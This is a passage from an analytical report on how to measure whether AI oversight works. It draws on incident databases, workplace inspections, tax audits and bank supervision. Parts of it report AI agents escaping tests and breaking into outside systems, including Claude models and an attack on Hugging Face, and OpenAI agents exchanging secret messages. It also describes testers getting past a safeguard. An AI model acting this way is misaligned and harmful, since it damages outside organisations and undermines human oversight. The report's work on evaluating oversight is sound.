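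California's reports are also hard for outsiders to use. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain them through public records requests, and that even the versions legislators receive may omit what companies call trade secrets. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could be accurate and still list no critical safety incidents for a year in which the governor's office counted "dozens" of cases of models escaping tests and exploiting weaknesses on outside platforms.

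The definition may soon change. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026). A wider definition would be an improvement, but it would make the count jump even if AI became no more dangerous. To keep the figures comparable, the state could also publish, for a few years, how many of the new reports would have qualified under the old rule.

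### What public databases and disclosures show

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incident Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They rely largely on news coverage, so they are best at capturing harms that someone noticed, traced to AI and thought worth publishing. A fraud victim who never learns that the caller's voice was artificial won't appear in any of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that scams, blackmail and other crimes using AI-generated content were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remained limited.

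Sorting the entries by severity is difficult. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least that well, but that is a low standard. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that an oversight body should sort incidents by facts that are easy to check, such as whether anyone died, how much money the victims lost, and whether an agent entered a system without permission.

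The developers' 2026 disclosures contain details that no database had. They establish that agents at more than one leading company broke into the systems of real organisations, but not how often this happens or whether it became more common in the summer.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic disclosed all three incidents on 30 July, but they had happened earlier and might never have been counted without the search. Part of that summer's surge in known incidents therefore came from companies looking for them. A company that disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for any.

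The disclosures are also selective. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate its incident, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. A victim and a news agency each revealed an OpenAI incident, which suggests weaknesses in the company's detection or its candour.

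Being open about the hack also exposed the developer to an investigation by California's attorney general. There were good reasons to investigate, but other developers will have noticed, much as employers notice which injury logs lead to inspections. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that looking for problems doesn't automatically lead to punishment. That would probably produce more reports, though anonymity would make it harder to match them with a second source. A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping the names itself and publishing only totals.

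### Choosing a denominator

Injuries are fairly easy to count because each one happens to a person, but AI incidents have no such natural unit. About 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI's agents were using to exchange secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. That could be counted as one incident, 700 or 17,600. AISI's July incident, with 19 actions in 10 test runs, raises the same question. The most sensible rule may be to count one incident per affected organisation and cause, and to record the number of agents and actions separately.

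Each kind of incident also needs its own measure of exposure.

| Kind of incident | Suitable denominator | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | Users, or conversations on that subject | The developer, and companies that build products on its model |
| An agent exceeds its permissions at work | Agent hours or completed tasks | The developer and its business customers |
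| An agent escapes from a test | Agent hours in tests, separated by level of internet access | The developer or outside evaluator running the test |
| An AI system in a hospital or bank makes a harmful error | Deployments, or decisions made | The hospital or bank |
| A criminal uses AI for fraud or hacking | All recorded frauds or attacks, to give the share involving AI | Police, insurers and cybersecurity agencies |

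Only rough versions of these figures are public. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. That number is little help in judging how often agents escape from tests, because almost none of those people were running such tests.

Agent hours are the closest match to the hours worked in an injury rate, but they are less stable. The amount of work a person does in an hour changes little from year to year, while a faster model may do in one hour what its predecessor did in ten. Its incident rate per hour could therefore rise even if each task became safer. Rates per task are also imperfect because tasks vary in length, so a regulator would do better to collect both hours and task counts and check whether the two rates move in the same direction.

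California already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law doesn't require the summaries to include agent hours, but the state could request the figure or add it when it revises the law. This denominator matters most for internal use, because developers run their strongest models internally before anyone outside has seen them. Nobody holds the figure for open-weight models, so the oversight body would have to estimate it from surveys or downloads.

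## Showing that oversight caused the change

Even if an AI oversight body had a complete count of incidents and a sound denominator, and the incident rate fell by a fifth in the year after it began work, it couldn't conclude that its oversight caused the fall. Incidents might have been declining anyway, or the body might have started just after an unusually bad year. Economists who study workplace inspections and tax audits have found ways to separate the effect of oversight from these other explanations, and some of their methods would work on AI developers.

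### Why things improve after a bad year

The simplest mistake is to credit oversight with an improvement that was already under way. American workplaces have become safer over several decades, so almost any safety programme launched in that time would have been followed by fewer injuries.

Regulators also tend to choose the worst firms to inspect. Levine testified to a House subcommittee that many American workplace inspections follow an accident or a complaint (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). Inspected firms therefore often have more injuries than uninspected ones, although the inspections didn't cause the extra injuries.

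Comparing the same firms before and after an inspection produces the opposite error. Injuries usually fall soon after a sharp rise, whether or not an inspector visits, because part of the rise was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If 1,000 equally safe firms average four injuries a year each, about 51 of them will have eight or more in a given year by chance, and those 51 will average 8.7. If inspectors visit them and change nothing, the average will still drop to about four the next year. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the inspectors had cut injuries by more than half.

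Regression to the mean can mislead specialists too. Researchers had concluded that audits made Americans in the top fifth of incomes pay less tax in later years. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) traced this result to a comparison between people audited in one year and unaudited people from several years. Some of the unaudited people's incomes had had longer to drift back towards ordinary levels. The negative effect disappeared once Boning and colleagues corrected this mismatch.

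Inspections can also change what gets recorded. Levine gives the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

Voluntary schemes also have a selection problem. OSHA runs one for firms with good safety practices, and its members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. But a firm must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in, so members would have below-average rates even if the scheme did nothing. An AI safety pledge that only careful developers sign has the same problem.

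Researchers deal with these problems by finding a group that went through the same period without the inspection:

effect = change in the inspected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose 25 of the 51 unlucky firms are chosen at random for inspection. Average injuries drop from 8.7 to 3.5 in those firms, and from 8.7 to 4 in the other 26. The estimated effect of inspection is then a reduction of 0.5 injuries per firm, not the full drop of 5.2. With so few firms, even the 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

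A lottery gives careless and careful firms the same chance of an inspection, so the inspected and uninspected groups differ at the start only by chance, and those differences matter less as the groups grow. If it seems wrong to leave any firm out, the regulator can inspect them all and use the lottery to set the order. The firms still waiting serve as the comparison group.

### Random inspections in California

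From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used this random selection in a *Science* paper that has the same title as Levine's testimony about it. They compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones, matching each inspected firm with the available firm in the same industry and region that was closest in number of employees. To avoid the record-keeping problem, they counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' logs.

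Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of compensation claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, as long as the researchers could follow it. They also looked for harm to the firms and found none, though they could rule it out more firmly for employment than for sales. The 95% range was from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise for employment, and from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise for sales.

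Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list it had picked from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves afterwards. Some of those may have been firms that the lottery selected and the inspectors then skipped. The US Department of Labor, which reviewed the paper, therefore classed the design as non-experimental and rated the evidence "moderate". Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" design, but the department's description seems fairer. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar paths before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

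Levine also estimated, very roughly, that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years. This assumes that all injury costs fall by 26%, as compensation claim costs did. If they instead fell by 9.4%, as injuries did, the saving would be about $86,000.

The result applies only to random inspections of single-site firms with at least ten employees in dangerous industries in one state. Whether inspections were random mattered a great deal in India.

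### More inspections of Indian factories

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with an Indian environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random also. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections had little effect because they went to the wrong plants, not because inspections don't work. The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. The regulator concentrated heavily on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten.

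The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the inspectors' freedom to decide where to go. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a mathematical model of a regulator that picks its targets using an imperfect signal of pollution, and set its main parameters using the experiment's results. In the simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra inspections, but the factor of three depends on the model being right. The regulator's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

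An AI institute should therefore still test the models it worries about most, even if choosing every test at random would make a cleaner experiment. It can choose at random among only the models it finds hard to rank. The experiment would then measure what an additional test achieves, which the institute needs to know when it asks for a larger budget, but it would understate the value of the institute's work as a whole.

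### What an audit changes in later years

Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection on the later conduct of the person or firm inspected. Tax data are useful for measuring it because people file a new return every year.

Boning and colleagues used random audits of US tax returns for 2006 to 2014. They matched each audited taxpayer with an unaudited one who had a similar return and nearly the same income, and tracked both for up to 14 years. Each audit initially raised $1,026 on average. Audited taxpayers then paid about $300 more tax a year than their matches, and were still paying more at the end of the period. After adjusting for the lower value of later money, the extra payments came to $3,258, or 3.2 times the initial amount. In the final published version, Boning and colleagues (2025) put the ratio at three or more. A tax authority that counted only the initial amount would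 miss most of the revenue the audit produced.

British results are smaller but show more about the cause. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 returns in a random audit programme and found that audits raised reported tax for at least five years. The extra tax came to 1.5 times the direct revenue from the audits, all of it from people whose returns had contained errors. Advani and colleagues think audits work by giving the authority accurate information about someone's income, which makes later misreporting easier to spot. That information goes out of date sooner when income varies from year to year, and the effect did fade faster for those types of income. If AI testing works the same way, a thorough test would affect a developer only until its models had changed enough to make the institute's knowledge out of date.

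Both studies used random audits, but most audits target suspicious returns, and many are now done by post. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary audits of self-employed Americans' 2014 returns. The data covered about 3,000 people audited in person, 14,000 by post and 360,000 not audited. The researchers reweighted the unaudited group to resemble the audited groups on more than 200 variables, including the risk score the IRS used to choose whom to audit, and then compared changes in reported tax.

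| Type of audit | Started before the next return | Started after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By post | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

The audits that started late couldn't have affected a return that the taxpayer had already filed, so any apparent effect on that return would have revealed a flaw in the comparison. Unlike a lottery, this check can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups, but Beer and colleagues found similar results for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013.

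Nobody knows why early postal audits backfired. Late postal audits worked, so the impersonal format alone can't explain it. Most people audited by post say in surveys that they have never had an audit, and 40% don't answer the letters. Some people may also conclude from a shallow check that the authority can't see much. Postal audits remain tempting because they cost $564 on average, against $6,418 in person. AI institutes will also be tempted to replace long visits with questionnaires and automated tests, and should check what developers do after each before treating them as equivalent.

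### The firms nobody inspected

Oversight can also change the conduct of people who only hear about it, which is called general deterrence. Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones can miss this effect entirely, because the uninspected firms have changed too.

Suppose 1,000 firms would each have ten injuries a year without inspectors. Fear of a visit reduces this to eight at every firm, and an actual visit reduces it to seven. Inspectors visit 100 firms. Comparing inspected with uninspected firms would show one fewer injury per inspected firm, or 100 in total. But the programme prevented three injuries at each of the 100 inspected firms and two at each of the other 900, or 2,100 in total. Even if a perfect lottery decided which firms to inspect, the comparison would measure the effect of a visit, not the effect of having inspectors. Levine and Boning and colleagues both note that their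 methods leave out general deterrence, the effect that the threat of inspection has on all firms.

Measuring how enforcement against one firm affects others requires comparing firms that heard about it with similar firms that did not. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used an OSHA publicity rule to do this. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Local newspapers and trade magazines often picked these up. A firm fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first case. Employers didn't know about the cutoff, so they couldn't negotiate a fine down to just below it. Johnson could therefore compare the neighbourhoods of firms just above and just below the cutoff almost as if OSHA had issued the press releases at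 random. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's fine, its inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's paper. Serious accidents also fell. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, so reading about a neighbour's fine appears to have had more effect than being inspected. Johnson calculated that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections.

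The multiple is less certain than the direction of the effect. Johnson's 2017 draft put it at at least 40. In Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect extends to workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, and the large total depends heavily on how many distant firms are affected. The study also covers only publicity for cases near the cutoff, so its results may not apply to much smaller or larger ones. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, which Johnson attributes to employers' fear of what workers would do with the information. Publishing an AI developer's failures may likewise achieve little unless customers, staff, insurers or legislators can act on them.

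### Six developers and twenty draws

An AI institute can't copy these studies by treating developers as if they were factories. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and the institute draws three by lottery for an extra round of testing. The number of possible draws is:

6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

If the extra testing had no effect, each developer would get the same result whichever three were drawn to receive it. Only one of the 20 possible draws would then pick the three best performers. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the testing did nothing, is therefore 1 in 20. This just reaches the usual 5% threshold, and it requires all three tested developers to outperform all three of the others. If even one tested developer did worse than one of the others, the p-value would be at least 2 in 20. A two-sided test,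 which checks for harmful effects as well as beneficial ones, would also give a p-value of at least 2 in 20.

Sorting six developers into three pairs of similar companies and drawing one from each pair would make the groups more alike, but it would leave only eight possible draws, so the p-value could not fall below 1 in 8. Drawing six of twelve developers without pairing would allow 924 draws, and so a much smaller p-value. The results would still be very noisy, because the companies differ so much in size, products and caution. Developers also copy one another's safeguards and hire one another's staff, so the untested group would pick up some of the benefit.

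DSIT, the department that runs AISI, lists small samples among the main obstacles to evaluating its investments in science and technology, because they make it hard to run experiments or form comparison groups (DSIT, 2025).

Outside events can sometimes substitute for a lottery in deciding who gets oversight, as researchers on bank supervision have also found. AISI's loss of access in September 2026 looks like such an event, because the White House policy behind it applied to every new frontier model, however safe. An evaluator could attack the models that launched without AISI's tests and see whether they had more serious flaws than models launched just before and after. But the loss of access affected only about four models from two companies. American officials were still testing those models, so at best the comparison would show what AISI adds to the American tests.

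### Drawing lots for smaller things

There are few AI developers, but an institute can assign its attention among their many models, safeguards and flaws. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering experiments first and, where a roll-out is gradual, suggests drawing lots to decide who gets access when. The guidance covers AI tools that government departments use themselves, but an institute with a queue could use the same method to decide what to examine first.

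Suppose 24 models already on the market are waiting for a detailed safety test and the institute can test four a month. It could choose the order at random. After three months, it would use ordinary accounts to run the same short set of attacks on all 24, and compare the 12 it had tested in detail with the 12 still waiting. No model would miss a test, because the institute couldn't test them all at once. The design works badly for unreleased models, because developers won't delay a launch to fit a random order. Developers may also replace a waiting model before its turn comes, or apply a repair to all their models at once, which would hide part of the effect.

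Randomly choosing which safeguards to examine avoids some of these difficulties because the comparison takes place within a single model. Suppose a model has 40 safeguards, each covering a different kind of dangerous request. The institute measures how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against each one. It then randomly selects 20, examines them closely and reports what it finds. Three months later, it repeats the measurement on all 40 with fresh attacks. If the success rate falls from 30% to 12% on the examined safeguards and from 30% to 24% on the rest, the estimated effect is a reduction of 12 percentage points. There are more than 100 billion ways to choose 20 safeguards from 40, so the number of possible draws no longer limits how small the p-value can be.

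The six-point fall in the unexamined group is ambiguous. The developer may have been improving everything anyway, in which case the institute is right to subtract the fall. Or the institute's report may have prompted a change that helped all 40 safeguards, in which case the fall should count towards the effect of oversight. Repair logs could help show which happened.

The most awkward question about AISI's record is how many of the flaws developers would have fixed without it. An institute could answer this by randomizing when it discloses flaws. Suppose it finds 60 minor flaws, reports a random 30 immediately, and holds the rest for 30 days. By the end of that period, the developer has fixed 24 of the reported flaws and six of the unreported ones. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The institute might have claimed credit for all 24 repairs,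 but only about 18 were due to its report.

No institute could defend withholding a serious flaw from a developer for an experiment, and results from less serious flaws may not apply to serious ones. Developers search harder for serious flaws, so they would probably have fixed more of them without the institute's help. For these flaws, the institute could ask the developer to deposit a sealed list of known problems with a third party before each report. Comparing the list with the report would show how many of the reported flaws were new to the developer, but not how many it was about to find.

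General deterrence is harder to measure because every frontier developer reads the same news within hours, whereas Johnson could compare neighbourhoods where people had read about a fine with others where they hadn't. An institute could compare topics instead. It could choose at random which of its findings to publish first, perhaps those on fraud but not yet those on stalking, and see whether *other* developers improved more on the published topics. This comparison would miss any deterrent effect that was equal across all topics.

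An institute could afford to do this. DSIT expects to spend roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it, and 1% of the government's total backing of £360 million for AISI would be £3.6 million. The bigger obstacle is getting developers to agree to repeated tests and share their repair logs. An institute should also write down the outcome it will measure before drawing lots, or it could later pick whichever measure happened to improve.

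### A dated trail from finding to fix

Sometimes evaluators have nothing to compare a case with, as when an institute finds one dangerous flaw in one model or advises one prime minister. The UK guidance recommends theory-based evaluation for complicated cases like these. The evaluator starts with a "theory of change", a written account of the steps by which the work should lead to its result and the assumptions behind each step, and then checks it against several kinds of evidence. Evaluators use contribution analysis to judge how far the work contributed to an outcome that also had other causes. In process tracing, a related method, they examine a single case closely for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't.

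Here is an invented trail for one flaw.

| Date | Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Testers get past a safeguard against writing malicious code | Institute's test log |
| 3 March | The institute sends the method to the developer | Time-stamped message |
| 4 March | The developer opens a repair ticket that cites the report | Developer's records |
| 12 March | The developer changes its filter | Code change linked to the ticket |
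| 14 March | The institute tries the method and 50 variations, and all fail | Institute's test log |
| 9 June | On the next model, 47 of the 50 variations still fail | Institute's test log |

The order of the dates is weak evidence that the report caused the repair, because the developer's own team might have been working on the same flaw. A repair dated 1 March would have ruled out the report as the cause, because it would have come before the report. The ticket that cites the report is much stronger evidence, since there would be little reason to cite it if it hadn't prompted the repair.

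An evaluator can put rough numbers on this with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the report caused the repair ÷ probability if it didn't)

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the report caused the repair. A repair ticket citing the report has an 80% chance of existing if it did, and a 10% chance if it didn't, since someone might have added the reference to work already under way. Finding the ticket raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Then the evaluator finds an internal message from February describing the same flaw. If that message is ten times as likely when the developer was already repairing the flaw, the odds fall to 0.8 to 1, or about 44%. The probabilities are guesses, but stating them lets the developer or a sceptic say which one is wrong. An evaluator without access to the developer's records would not have seen the February message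 and would have stopped at 89%.

Real trails can provide convincing evidence for a small claim. Burnham read parts of AISI's letter aloud to MPs, so it certainly shaped what he told them. Contribution analysis would have to address whether he would have proposed the same four principles without it.

A good evidence trail can establish that an institute's report led to a particular repair and that the repair still worked three months later, but not how much risk the repair removed. The UK guidance states that theory-based methods "do not aim to give a precise quantification" of impact. The trail also can't show whether attackers simply moved to another model. It can show how long the flaw would have lasted without the report only if the developer's records include that information.

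Institutes will also be tempted to publish their best trail and let readers assume the others resemble it. An outside evaluator could prevent this by drawing 20 cases at random from all the flaws the institute reported that year, including those nobody fixed. If the trail holds up in 11 of the 20, the institute can reasonably claim to have caused repairs to about half of the flaws it reported that year, with a margin of roughly 22 percentage points either way. The evaluator could use the other nine to identify where the process failed. The developer may have already known about the flaw, disputed the finding, or made a repair that didn't carry over to the next model.

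## When the harm is rare and catastrophic: the record of bank supervision

Experiments and evidence trails work for flaws that an institute finds in large numbers. They are little use for a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help, because overseers can't wait for enough pandemics to compare. Bank supervisors, the officials who check that banks are safe, have a similar problem because the failures they most want to prevent are rare and very costly.

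### How little a quiet record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same probability, p, every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest yearly risk that still fits a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

At 95% confidence, a hundred years without a disaster rule out only a yearly risk above about 3%. The three years since AISI began work rule out only a yearly risk above 63%. Even if the yearly risk had been 50%, the chance of three years without a disaster would have been one in eight.

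Measuring the effect of oversight takes far longer. Suppose it cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need this many years of record:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

That is 4,700 years with oversight, containing about 23 disasters, and another 4,700 without it, containing about 47.

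If an evaluator initially thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1%, then by Bayes' rule, ten years without a disaster raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 51%. A disaster would be stronger evidence, but it would only double the odds in favour of the higher figure. Neither a quiet decade nor a single catastrophe would therefore prove whether oversight works.

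Bank supervisors can at least pool data from many banks. Observing 500 banks for ten years yields 5,000 bank-years, although these provide less information than 5,000 independent trials because failures cluster in bad times. With twelve frontier AI developers, it would take almost 400 years to collect 4,700 developer-years.

### What bank supervisors measure instead

Bank supervisors watch for precursors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely. The most familiar is low capital. A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, so a bank with $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts can lose $8 billion before it becomes insolvent. Supervisors also check liquidity, meaning whether the bank has enough cash and easily sold assets to pay depositors who want their money back.

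American examiners combine such figures with their own judgement in confidential ratings. They score each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. When they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent, which stays open until the bank fixes the problem. In a stress test, the supervisor or the bank calculates what would happen to the bank's capital or liquidity in an imagined crisis, such as a recession or a sudden rise in interest rates.

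There is evidence linking some of these measures to real danger. *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that ratings from on-site inspections help to predict financial distress. Stress tests also appear to reduce risk, because tested banks lend less to risky borrowers. Some of that lending moves to banks that are not tested, much as an attacker blocked by one AI model can try another. The reviewers work for central banks and supervisory bodies, so they have some interest in finding that supervision works, but they also report unfavourable studies.

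### The bank with 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Deposit insurance did not cover most of the bank's deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The state closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, before customers could withdraw that money.

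The US Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own part in the failure a few weeks later. Its examiners had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Anyone judging the examiners by counting their findings would have thought them unusually active.

Many of those findings had little to do with why the bank failed. Of the 31 on the Federal Reserve's list, six concern liquidity, one concerns interest rates, and about 15 concern computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners neither ranked their findings by importance nor aimed them at the financial risks that mattered. That criticism is largely fair, but examiners issued all six liquidity findings in November 2021, 16 months before the run, so the bank had plenty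 of warning about one of the two problems that caused its failure.

Examiners were slow to lower the bank's ratings. They had rated its liquidity "strong" in May 2021. When they found six liquidity problems that November, staff doubted whether they could reasonably change a rating so soon after confirming that the company was satisfactory. The first downgrade of any kind since 2017 came in August 2022, and even then the liquidity rating dropped only from "strong" to "satisfactory". The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also criticised the delay.

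Supervisors of mid-sized banks used a misleading standard indicator, "core" deposits as a share of assets, which made Silicon Valley Bank's funding seem stable. The indicator excluded some kinds of deposits that customers tend to withdraw quickly, but it included the large uninsured deposits that they withdrew in March 2023.

From July 2022 the bank also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. Managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the problem. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a federal rule and should have led to an urgent finding. The Federal Reserve would not have run its own stress test on the bank until 2024, because the rules gave fast-growing banks a long time to adjust.

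### Finding, escalating and correcting

A supervisor has to find a weakness, escalate if the bank is slow to act, and make sure the bank corrects it. Escalating means adding pressure, for example by lowering a rating or imposing a formal agreement. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervision failed mostly after supervisors had found the weaknesses.

| Stage | Liquidity | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Examiners issued six findings in November 2021 | Examiners noted weaknesses in the 2020 and 2021 examinations but issued no formal finding until November 2022 |
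| Escalating | They lowered the bank's rating one step, to satisfactory, in August 2022 | They planned a downgrade but had not completed it |
| Correcting | All six findings were still open when the bank failed | The finding was still open when the bank failed |

Staff also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing how it managed liquidity and other risks. The bank failed before they delivered it.

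The best single measure of this gap would have been the age of each serious open finding, alongside what the supervisor had done about it. On the day the bank closed, the six liquidity findings had been open for 493 days. The interest rate finding had been open for only 115 days because examiners had previously offered the same criticism as informal advice. A finding's age should therefore be counted from the day anyone first records the weakness.

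The average time to close a finding would have been a worse measure because it omits findings that are still open. If a bank fixes six problems in 60 days each and leaves four open for more than a year, its average closing time is 60 days. The share of all findings fixed within 90 days is 60%, because it counts the four open ones as not fixed.

None of this would have forced anyone to act. The Federal Reserve's central staff, who assess its regional offices, rated the San Francisco office's supervision of such banks "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they praised the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank for its planning and "superior ability". The team may have deserved the praise, but it still had not got the bank to fix its liquidity problems.

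Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, and the review acknowledges that it is hard to tell from a single failure how much each of several causes contributed. Other banks have survived with old findings still unresolved. A supervisor would need to compare many banks to learn how long a finding can remain unresolved before it signals danger.

### What happens when examiners leave

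One bank failure also doesn't show that supervision doesn't work, because the failures it prevents leave no record. Two studies used chance differences in geography to estimate what would happen with more or less supervision.

In the 1980s a federal supervisor of savings institutions, which took deposits and mainly made home loans, moved one of its regional offices. According to Bank Director, 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision department refused to move and left. Most of the remaining 11 were junior administrators, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. In 1986 Washington sent 250 supervisors and examiners from around the country to catch up.

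The examiners left because they didn't want to relocate, which had nothing to do with how safe the local institutions were. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) therefore treats their departure as a natural experiment. Institutions that lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. A regional slump could produce a similar pattern, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the researchers separated its effects from those of losing examiners.

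*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied how extra supervisory attention affects banks. Supervisors' time records showed that the largest banks in each supervisory district received more attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank with $30 billion of assets might be the largest in one district but only the tenth largest in another, so the study compared top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had safer loans and more stable results, and were less affected by industry downturns. They did not have lower profits or slower growth.

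Matching can't remove every difference, since being the biggest bank in a region may itself encourage caution. But the two studies used different methods, periods and types of institution, and both found less risk where there was more supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche's result is especially useful for measurement, because the same loss of oversight increased both the precursors of failure (risky loans and weak capital) and failure itself. Neither study shows which of an examiner's activities reduced risk.

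### Advice on judging supervisors, and a change of course in America

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, called measuring supervisors' impact "a relatively new area" in its *Report on the impact and accountability of banking supervision* (2015). Its current guidelines, *Nature of prudential supervision* (2026), recommend indicators covering resources, activities, banks' responses and the health of the banking system. They describe the indicators of the system's health as the most relevant but also the hardest to interpret, because it is difficult to prove what caused a change.

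Hilbers, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the effects of financial sector supervision*, offered four lessons, which Badev and colleagues summarise. The most practical is to start small. A supervisor can plausibly show that an inspection improved one bank's governance, but will struggle to show that its work made the whole financial system more stable. Badev and colleagues found almost no research on how supervisors can measure the effect of their specific activities, so much of this advice rests on experience and reasoning.

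In *The quest for supervisory effectiveness*, Hernández de Cos (2026) focuses on the gap between finding problems and correcting them. The speech, by the head of the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks), urges supervisors to tie ratings to action, separate serious findings from minor ones, and track each finding with set steps for escalation. It also asks them to decide how much risk of their own failure they will tolerate, since a policy of no bank failures would stop banks from taking reasonable risks. AI institutes could adopt the same practices, although society can tolerate a bank failure more easily than a catastrophe that kills millions.

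American supervisors have narrowed their focus. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Federal Reserve staff to concentrate on acting early and in proportion to the risk. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the principles that November, it said they would direct examiners towards "material financial risks". Guynn and Williams (2026) replaced them the following April with a fuller version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*.

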